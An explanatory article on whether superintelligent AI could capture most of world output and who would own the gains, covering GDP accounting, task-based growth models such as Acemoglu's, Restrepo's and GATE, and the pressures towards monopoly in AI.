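# The economic value of superintelligence: could AI capture most of world output, and who would own the gains?

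## What would it mean for AI to capture most of world output?

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI and several rivals hope to build it, and some of the people who run and fund these companies expect it to earn more than any product in history. They reason that employers worldwide spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on wages, and that much of this money might go to whoever sold a machine that did the same work better and more cheaply. In the strongest versions of the idea, a handful of AI companies end up with most of the world's output.

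Two related terms come up just as often. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, and some writers include physical work done through robots. Transformative AI is AI of any kind that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A narrow system that remade manufacturing would be transformative without being general, while a superintelligence that nobody used would not be transformative.

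Most of the economic argument concerns AGI rather than superintelligence, because a machine can compete for ordinary workers' wages without outperforming the best people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that opposes building AGI, attributes the investment in it to the prospect that AGI could "directly, one-for-one, replace workers", whereas less capable AI only makes them more productive. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, lawyers and academics who opposed the company's restructuring, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI differently, as a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Such a system could sell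 very well while most of the world's wages still went to people, so it matters which definition a forecaster uses.

### Altman's remark of 2019

Altman gave the best-known statement of the idea in spring 2019, when the technology journalist Connie Loizos interviewed him at an event for StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. According to a report by the technology writer Brian Merchant for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no current plans to. It had made investors only a "soft promise" that, once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. People laughed, and Altman said he actually believed it.

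In the same interview he named what he saw as the trouble with success: "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". That, he went on, "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." (*Not for Private Gain* dates the remark to 2020, but the recording in its footnote went online on 18 May 2019.)

In physics, a light cone is the region that a flash of light can ever reach from the place and moment where it began. Nothing travels faster than light, so nothing that happens there and then can affect anything outside that region. Altman's phrase therefore covers everything that people or their machines could ever reach. World output, the market value of what one planet produces in a year, is much smaller. He also hedged with an "if" and a "maybe", and he was describing a danger. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2019) had capped its first investors' returns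 at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

### Value created, value kept, and who owns it

Altman's sentence combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is about how much value AI creates, meaning how much better off it makes people. The second is about value capture, the part of that value that AI's makers keep as profit. The third is about who owns those profits.

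A technology can create value without its makers capturing much of it. In July 2025 Altman compared AI with the transistor, whose value, he said, "sort of diffused throughout all of society" (Fortune, 2025). Chipmakers made money, but no company collects a fee on everything that contains a transistor. If AI follows that course, it could double world output while the companies that train it remain middling businesses. This remark and the one he made six years earlier imply similar views of how much value AI could create, but they suggest different answers about who would keep it.

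Even if a single company captured an enormous share of the gains, that would not settle who owned them. Its stock might belong to a few founders, to pension funds with millions of members or to a state's investment fund. It might also belong mostly to a charity, which is roughly what OpenAI planned in 2019, when it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. In the interview, Altman granted that OpenAI might capture the value and objected only to one group of investors owning it. Concentrated ownership can also matter little, since a family that owned all of an AI company with thin profits would not be on course to own much of the world's wealth.

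### What counts as output

World output, or gross world product, is the market value of all the final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Final goods are the ones people buy to use, such as bread, as opposed to the flour a baker turns into it. For 2025, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from World Bank data, gives $118.35 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives $118.2 trillion and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. The IMF also publishes a 2025 total of $210.3 trillion that adjusts for price differences between countries, since a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. Both totals are valid, but the smaller total of about $118 trillion is the better comparison for an AI company's earnings, which are measured at market exchange rates.

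Statisticians calculate the total by adding up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus whatever it bought from other producers and used up. They then add taxes on products and subtract subsidies. The result also measures total income, as Our World in Data notes, because whatever a firm has left after paying its suppliers goes to somebody as wages, profit, interest or tax.

Suppose an AI company sells $1 trillion of services to other firms in a year and buys $600 billion of chips and electricity to provide them. Its customers use the services to make $3 trillion of final goods. For simplicity, assume the customers buy nothing else from other firms, the chip and power suppliers buy nothing, and the chips wear out within the year.

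| | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power suppliers | $0.6 trillion | $0 | $0.6 trillion |
| AI company | $1.0 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Firms that use the AI | $3.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Sum | $4.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $3.0 trillion |

The AI company's revenue is $1 trillion and its value added is $400 billion. If it pays its staff $100 billion and has no other costs, its profit is $300 billion. World output is $118 trillion, so the company's value added is 0.34% of it and its profit is 0.25%. Its revenue divided by world output is 0.85%, but that isn't a share of output, because revenue includes the cost of inputs that other firms have already counted in their own sales. Sales along the chain add up to $4.6 trillion, although the world got only $3 trillion of goods, because the cost of the chips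 and power is counted in the suppliers' sales, in the price of the AI service and again in the price of the goods. If every firm's revenue were divided by world output, the results would add up to far more than 100%.

In real national accounts, statisticians treat chips as investment because they last several years, so they do not subtract the cost of chips from the buyer's value added. GDP does not subtract the chips' later depreciation either. An AI company can therefore contribute a good deal to GDP while making little profit, or a loss.

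Half of world output in 2025 was about $59 trillion, or the combined value added of nearly 150 companies like the one in the example.

If a rival then forces the AI company to cut its prices by a quarter, customers pay $750 billion for the same services and still make $3 trillion of goods. The company's value added falls to $150 billion and its profit falls by five-sixths, to $50 billion, even though its AI is as useful as before. The $250 billion that customers save stays with them, or goes to their own customers if competition makes them cut prices too.

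World output does not include all the value that buyers get from goods. If they would have paid up to $5 trillion for goods that cost them $3 trillion, the $2 trillion difference is consumer surplus, which is not counted in company revenue or world output. A cheap AI can therefore be worth a great deal to its users while adding little to GDP, and a free answer that saves somebody a $200 consultation may even lower GDP.

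### Wages, capital income and rent

The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to people for working. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that estimates the share worldwide, includes employees' pay and benefits, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their work. The capital share is roughly the rest, made up of the profits, interest and rents that people and institutions receive because they own assets.

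Workers receive a little over half of world output. The ILO estimated their share at 52.3% in 2022, according to Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024), and it stayed there in 2023 and 2024. Roadblock Radio, a small news site, reports 52.6% for 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015. The 2024 and 2025 figures probably come from different rounds of estimation, so the higher 2025 figure is not evidence of a recovery. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* also records a fall between 2015 and 2025. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947.

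Applied to $118 trillion, the global share makes the world's pay something like $62 trillion. For an AI industry to take most of world output, then, it would have to absorb a sum about as large as everything the world's workers earn, or make the total very much bigger and keep most of the addition. The changes on record are tiny by comparison. Over the two decades to 2024 labour's share fell by 1.6 percentage points, and the ILO thought that alarming enough to put a price on it, $2.4 trillion a year in lost pay, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. (The sum implies a world total of about $150 trillion, so the ILO was evidently not converting at market exchange rates.)

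Altman wrote in February 2025 that the "balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. A falling labour share would not by itself mean that AI companies were getting the money. Landlords, banks, power companies and chipmakers also receive capital income, and any of them might gain more from cheap AI than the firms that train it.

Economists also divide profit into an ordinary return on investment and economic rent. Rent is income above what it takes to bring a resource into use, and it usually exists because the resource is scarce or because something keeps competitors away. Suppose investors put $1 trillion into the AI company in the example and would have settled for 8% a year. Then $80 billion of its $300 billion profit is an ordinary return and $220 billion is rent. After the price cut, the remaining $50 billion is less than the ordinary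 return, and investors would be slow to put in more. Workers can earn rent too, as when a company pays a star researcher many times what it would take to keep her in the field. The distinction matters for sharing the gains because a tax that falls only on rent should not, in principle, discourage investment, whereas one that cuts into the ordinary return will.

### Why market value is a different kind of number

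A company's market value is the price of all its shares, which is today's price for a claim on all its future profits. Output is measured in dollars per year. Comparing the two can be useful, much like comparing the price of a house with its owner's salary, but the result is not the company's share of output.

If investors expect a company to earn a steady profit P forever and want a yearly return of r, they will pay about P/r for it. If they expect the profit to grow at a rate g, they will pay about P/(r − g). With a profit of $300 billion and a required return of 8%, the AI company in the example is worth $3.75 trillion without growth and $10 trillion with growth of 5% a year. Its profit this year is 0.25% of world output in both cases. The chipmaker Nvidia's valuation rose from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion in 2024, according to Merchant. The 2024 valuation equals about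 2.7% of world output that year, but it reflects expected future profits, so it does not mean that Nvidia received 2.7% of the world's income.

Totals that cover several years cause similar confusion. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, and said this was probably too low. Mint printed the figure beside a world GDP of $118 trillion, which makes it look like nearly a fifth of world output. But if the count starts in 2026, the figure should be compared with six years of output. That is around $850 trillion on the IMF's projections, with the missing years filled in, so the share is below 3%. The estimate is also of economic impact, which is not the same as revenue or profit.

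*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) separates these quantities in a calculation. It supposes that transformative AGI is worth $100 trillion a year and that Anthropic has a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years, which implies a valuation of $10 trillion before discounting for time. Anthropic's valuation was then $4 billion, and the paper treats the gap as decent, if imperfect, evidence that informed investors did not expect such AI by 2043. The inference is weaker than it looks because different combinations of the formula's four inputs can produce the same valuation. Investors would also have arrived at $4 billion if they thought Anthropic had a 1 in 25,000 chance of capturing 10% of the value, or a 10% chance of capturing only 0.004% because of competition.

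## How much could superintelligence add to world output?

People who expect enormous returns from AI usually start with the world's wages, which total about $62 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use a rounder figure of $50 trillion and argue that potential gains of that size could justify spending far more on AI than anyone does now. Wages are a sensible first measure, but they reflect the current price and amount of work, and both would change if machines could do the work cheaply.

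### Output as a list of tasks

Economists who study automation treat production as a long list of tasks. A hospital has to diagnose patients, clean floors and bill insurers, and for each task it can use people or machines. When a machine becomes the cheaper way to do a task, the hospital switches, and the people who used to do it move to other work. Output rises because the same workforce gets more done.

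For small changes, the gain from using AI for a task is roughly the task's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the fraction saved. Suppose AI takes over work that accounts for a tenth of the world's wages, or $6.2 trillion, and does it at half the cost. That saves $3.1 trillion, or 2.6% of world output. Output rises by that amount only once, so if the change takes ten years, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth over that decade.

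Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, got a famously low answer with this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. According to *AI Economics* (2026), a researcher's blog post, he started from the tasks that GPT-4 could in principle do, which account for 18–19% of wages, and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for about one in four of them. That leaves 4.6% of US tasks, the figure he gave in Fortune (2024). Experiments from 2022 and 2023 suggested that AI could cut an hour's task to about 45 minutes, but the saving in total cost is smaller because wages are only part of what a task costs. He estimated that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by 0.62% over ten years.

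Those inputs describe the AI of 2023. *AI Economics* compares them with data that Anthropic published in January 2026 on what workers used its Claude models for. The tasks covered a similar share of wages, but an hour's work now took about six minutes, and the one-in-four filter was no longer needed because people were already using the tool. On those figures, AI adds 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06. These higher figures probably overstate AI's effect, since people bring a chatbot the tasks it does well. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had already reached 0.7 points a year in 2024 by changing some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55% over a decade,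 according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

American productivity statistics don't yet show clearly whether AI is raising productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Other economists answered that new general-purpose technologies follow a J-curve, in which years of heavy investment hide the early gains. But productivity could look just as flat if AI did little. Alex Imas, in his regularly updated review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first agreed that the gains people saw in individual tasks were missing from the national totals. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, though he doesn't regard the question as closed.

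### If machines could do every task

All these estimates concern AI that helps with some of today's work. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen if AI could do all of it. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) He assumes that a finite amount of computing is enough to do any job, including therapy and, through machines, physical work, and that the world's supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

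Restrepo then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. The economy has to keep doing more bottleneck work as it grows, or the price of that work would rise without limit. Producing food and energy are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity, and its price stays bounded, while the rest of the economy expands. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

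The number of people is roughly fixed, so an economy that left any bottleneck entirely to people would sooner or later find that it was paying more for the work than the computing would cost. Machines therefore end up in every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, more computers are of limited use without more people to work with them. Afterwards a person is in effect a small addition to the stock of computers, and output grows as fast as Q does.

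Workers then earn what it would cost to replace them. If an AI needs $15 of computing to do an hour's bookkeeping, a bookkeeper earns $15 an hour, and in the long run her wage stays at about that level however rich the world becomes. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. Labour's share of income is at most H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as computing grows.

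Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a while. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does to do a person's work, the world would need 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing to match its people, which is 16 to 23 doublings. More efficient AI would shorten the wait. His long-run figure for computing is 10^54, which would make the contribution of human labour tiny by comparison.

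Total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so the workers must already be producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help to expand those supplies. The argument also covers only total wages. Some workers' pay would drop suddenly if computing were plentiful and each new algorithm took over a task at once, whereas scarce computing would make firms automate gradually and give people time to change jobs.

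On these assumptions, total wages do not limit how much AI could be worth, because output keeps growing with computing power long after machines have matched the whole workforce. Nearly all the income goes to the owners of the computers, who may not be the companies that train the AI. But this growth requires machines that can do every bottleneck task.

### What happens if some tasks are left over

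A two-good economy shows how much the leftover tasks matter. AI makes good X, people make good Z, and total output is

Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with the other when relative prices change. When σ is low, buyers want the two goods together, like cars and roads, and when it is high, they will accept one in place of the other. At first X and Z both equal 1, so output is 1 and buyers spend half their money on each. Then AI raises X to 100 while Z stays at 1.

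| σ | Output | Price of X relative to Z | X's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1/10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1/100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 1/10 | 91% |

When σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ equals −1, so Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.505 = 1.98. Even an infinite supply of X would raise output only to 2, because the term for Z stays at 0.5. X becomes so cheap that its makers' sales, measured in units of output, fall from 0.5 to 0.02, although they sell a hundred times as much. When σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and the same hundredfold increase in X gives Y = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.25. X's price falls only tenfold relative to Z's, and its makers' sales rise from 0.5 to 27.5, which is most of the economy's output.

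In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls tasks that still need a person "weak links" because they limit output even when AI does the other tasks. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very fast, but according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), he expects it to have only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two.

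Jones and Tonetti derived a formula for the gain. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. They also consider automating everything people do at a computer, which they represent as half of all paid work and a third of GDP. This would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3, and by half at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

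Jones and Tonetti's reading of history supports the emphasis on leftover tasks. They estimate that productivity growth in American businesses came mostly from automating new tasks. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 and had only kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate rests on a measurement they call "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks firms had automated each year. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's answer, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

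Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, the formula implies that unlimited automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 at a σ of 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.

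### Why GATE gives much faster growth

The research group Epoch AI got far higher numbers from *GATE* (2025), a model that also has bottlenecks. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the world's stock of computing. Training AI with more computing lets it do more kinds of task, and running it on more computing adds "digital workers" to each task it can do. Digital and human workers produce output, some of which pays for more chips. An imaginary planner, who normally knows the future, chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

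Potlogea and Ho, who wrote up the results for Epoch AI, were surprised by how early growth accelerated. It passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, the economy still grows 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

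GATE's default settings also produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. The IMF forecasts 3.4% for that year (Asoodani, 2026, *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*). GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a fifth of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but they admit that investors may see something that the model leaves out. When Epoch AI (2025) released the model, it warned users not to treat the results as precise predictions. Some odd results may also come from errors in the optimisation, according to the Epoch AI documentation.

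Part of the gap between GATE's and Jones and Tonetti's estimates comes from σ, which measures how readily people would swap one task for another. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. With GATE's value, their formula implies that unlimited automation of a third of GDP would add 87% to output instead of 19%. The only outside estimate Jones and Tonetti discuss, 0.4 to 0.5, is for capital and labour as a whole, so it doesn't directly measure substitution between tasks. Nobody has good evidence on how buyers would behave if a third of the economy became nearly free.

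The other part is about how much work AI can automate and how quickly. In GATE, enough computing can automate any task, and AI can replace workers without robots or other equipment, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the record since 1950. A forecaster who heard Jones speak objects to this on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, but the forecaster expects at least 30%, believing automation will come sooner than they allow. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes weak links. Research may also have weak links. Trammell, whose July 2026 report appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back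 by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

Whatever its parameters, GATE cannot be used to estimate how much AI companies would earn. A single planner makes all the decisions, so the model has no competing firms, monopoly prices or shareholders.

### What would stay scarce

If machine-made goods became as cheap as X does at a low σ, people would spend most of their money on whatever was still scarce. Imas, a Chicago economist who is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks much of it would go on services that people want from other people. He calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality in it. He thinks the relevant question is whether buyers would pay more for a person to do the job when a machine could do it just as well.

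In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses farming as a precedent. He notes that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though Americans eat more than they did then. People can only eat so much, so as they got richer they spent the extra money on other things. He cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend relatively more on labour-intensive services.

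Imas also has some experimental evidence from a study with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints made either by a person or with AI. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For AI prints, the increase was 21%. Art is the easiest case for the theory, though, and nobody has comparable figures for nurses or accountants. He thinks labour's share of income could fall a long way, but not to zero.

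Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that human services will come to dominate spending. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that automation would give people all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way.

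Trammell describes Moore's law as the value of a given amount of computation halving every 18 months, because the world runs out of valuable uses for it as fast as chipmakers supply more. That is how X behaves at a low σ. But Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Both can be true because better AI lets an old chip do more valuable work, which raises its rent, while making last year's quality of answer cheaper. If people keep finding new uses for computing that fast, its owners' share of the economy will grow.

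### Growth forecasts and measurements in 2026

Economists as a group expect much slower growth than GATE projects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in each group was annual US growth of 2.5%. The resulting working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares this with typical official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

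Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI in 2030 performs like a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2050 under this scenario was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1.0% to 7.0%. The scenario would make the American economy $11 trillion a year larger by 2050 than under their ordinary forecast, but that is still little growth for a world in which machines can do most jobs. Some of the economists pointed to slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption would explain slow growth in 2030 better than in 2050. Others mentioned shortages of chips and power, ageing populations and the fact that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth.

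So far, AI has appeared in economic statistics mostly as spending. Epoch AI found that US investment in data centres and their equipment rose from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% by the first quarter of 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that AI-driven demand is lifting the economies of countries that supply the technology, while war in the Middle East is hurting energy importers. The IMF kept its forecast for world growth in 2026 at 3.0%, close to the recent average.

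The statistics miss some of this activity. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes one gap. Nvidia designs its chips in America, pays Taiwanese firms to make them and sells them to foreign companies that build servers. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, Nvidia sells it for $40,000 and an American data centre pays $50,000 for the finished server. American GDP counts the $50,000 of investment and then subtracts $50,000 of imports. It should also count $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but it misses them because the chip never crosses the American border before reaching the server maker, so there is no customs record. Taiwan correctly leaves out the $30,000 too, so it is missing from measured world output. Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. The latest quarterly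 growth figure was 1.5%.

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tries to measure the AI sector as though it were a country trading with the human economy. It estimates the sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.2% of world output. Adjusted for quality, that output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Spending on AI grew far less, so most of the rise reflects a steep fall in the price of a given amount of AI. The sector's apparent size therefore depends on whether one counts what it produces or what people pay for it.

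### Goods that do not exist yet

So far this section has dealt with work that people already do. Superintelligence might also make things that nobody can buy today, such as drugs for diseases that are now incurable. Economists can't estimate the value of such goods from the wage bill or, as Patel and Imas agreed, by surveying demand for them. But new goods could greatly affect how much AI earns, because they are the main way spending on machine-made things can keep growing once people have enough of the old ones.

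New goods make economic growth a poor measure of progress. Statisticians calculate real growth by weighting the growth in the quantity of each good by that good's share of spending. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives the example of an economy that makes a single good, whose output grows 2% a year. Then full automation arrives, along with a second good. For 14 years productivity in both rises 30% a year, and people choose to put all the extra capacity into good 2, until it takes 66 of every 67 dollars they spend. From then on the supply of good 1 doubles every year while the supply of good 2 stays constant. Good 1 has a weight of 1/67, so measured growth is 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, measured growth would be 100% a year, but everyone would be worse off.

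In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel argued that this was still the familiar bottleneck effect, since it comes from the shape of people's wants and would occur even if good 2 had always existed. He is right algebraically. Trammell's point is that the effect can appear even after machines have taken over all production, so full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth in GDP. In a later essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) compares the process to publishing. Anyone can now have unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers have moved their spending to new books, so the explosion in old ones doesn't show up in the growth figures. Societies with higher GDP tend to be better off in any given year, but Trammell claims that this is little help in judging which of two possible futures would be better.

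Statistics offices also have a more ordinary problem with new goods, which is easier to fix. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, which can be large when a new product is free. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds this surplus, which they estimate with experiments in which people make real choices about giving up products such as Facebook.

These distortions affect growth rates much more than an AI company's share of world output, because calculating a share doesn't require comparing quantities over time. If people came to spend most of their income on new goods that only AI could make, the companies selling them could take a large share of world output even if measured output was barely growing.

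## How could a few AI companies end up with most of the gains?

A seller can charge at most the extra value its product gives the buyer over the next best option. If a task is worth $100 to a firm when the best AI model does it and $90 when a free model does it, the firm will pay at most $10 for the best model. If running that model costs $2, the seller's profit is at most $8. The other $90 stays with the firm, or goes to its customers if competition makes the firm cut its prices.

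The ceiling is higher when the alternative costs money or is awkward to adopt. In general

p ≤ (V − V′) + p′ + s

where p is the most the seller can charge, V and V′ are what the task is worth with the best model and with the alternative, p′ is the alternative's price, and s is the cost of switching to it. To reach the ceiling everywhere, the seller would also need a separate price for every task.

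How much an AI company can charge depends on the buyer's next best option, which for most work has always been a person. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping costs an employer $30, and an AI can do it equally well with $2 of computing. If only one company has such an AI, it can charge almost $30 and keep nearly $28. If a second company has one too, they can undercut each other, and the price falls towards $2. AI companies could therefore collect much of the world's $62 trillion wage bill only if buyers who turned down a leading company's AI had to hire people. Even then, the most a company could charge might fall, because bookkeepers who had lost their jobs might offer to work for $20 an hour.

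### Expensive training and cheap use

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that training costs push AI towards monopoly. A developer pays a large sum to train a general model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each kind of work, and little each time somebody uses it. A company with ten times as many customers spreads the training bill over ten times as many sales. The same model can also edit copy, plan holidays and check code, so the company can spread the bill across industries too.

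Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and they report that such spending has been roughly tripling every year. If that continued, a training run would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2031.

Suppose customers pay AI companies a total of $250 billion a year above running costs, and each company must spend $100 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market has room for two companies but not three. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $300 billion while the market only doubles to $500 billion, there is room for one. Korinek and Vipra see a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one seller can serve more cheaply than several can. But the market for AI is also growing, and they don't know whether it or the cost of staying at the frontier will rise faster.

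High training costs lead to lasting profit only if most competitors give up and rich newcomers stay away once the survivors raise their prices. While two companies have similar models, each gains by cutting its price as long as a sale still covers the cost of running the model, so neither may earn back what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this. They also point out that Elon Musk's company xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. Newcomers might stay away if they expected the survivors to cut prices again as soon as they arrived. Digital platforms went through something similar in the 2000s, when years of losses ended in a shake-out and the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

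### Learning from use

A developer can also use data from a popular model's users to improve it, which may attract more users. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is weaker in AI than it was for digital platforms, because user data is not the main way models improve. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the company that is behind, if each extra batch of data adds much less than the last.

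The loop should be stronger where nobody else can get the data. An AI that keeps a firm's books could improve by recording which entries an auditor later corrected. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, expects control over this kind of feedback to remain valuable after good models become cheap. But he also expects firms with valuable knowledge to keep their records away from AI companies and train their own models, in which case the firms would get the benefit.

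Switching costs also help the leader. If moving to the free model costs the firm in the first example $5 in retraining and rewritten software, the most the leader can charge rises from $10 to $15. That could support a profitable software business, but the leader still wouldn't capture most of the $100.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A company's lead might also grow by itself. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models uses them to build the next generation faster than its competitors can. If building better models gets harder only slowly, the leader pulls further ahead with each generation. In the extreme case, its AI improves itself without human help and the other labs never catch up.

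The gap can widen even if the leader gains no time at all. Suppose a rival always matches the leader's model six months later. If the ability of models, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader's is 1.4 times as good as the rival's. If ability rises tenfold a year, the leader's is 3.2 times as good, although the rival is still only six months behind. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists on a downhill stretch, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. (Its own subject is how far poor countries will fall behind if they adopt AI late.)

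Anthropic appears to be using its best models this way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed a model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Its staff were using the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic also reported signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating, though Model 2 was a smaller advance than the previous big one.

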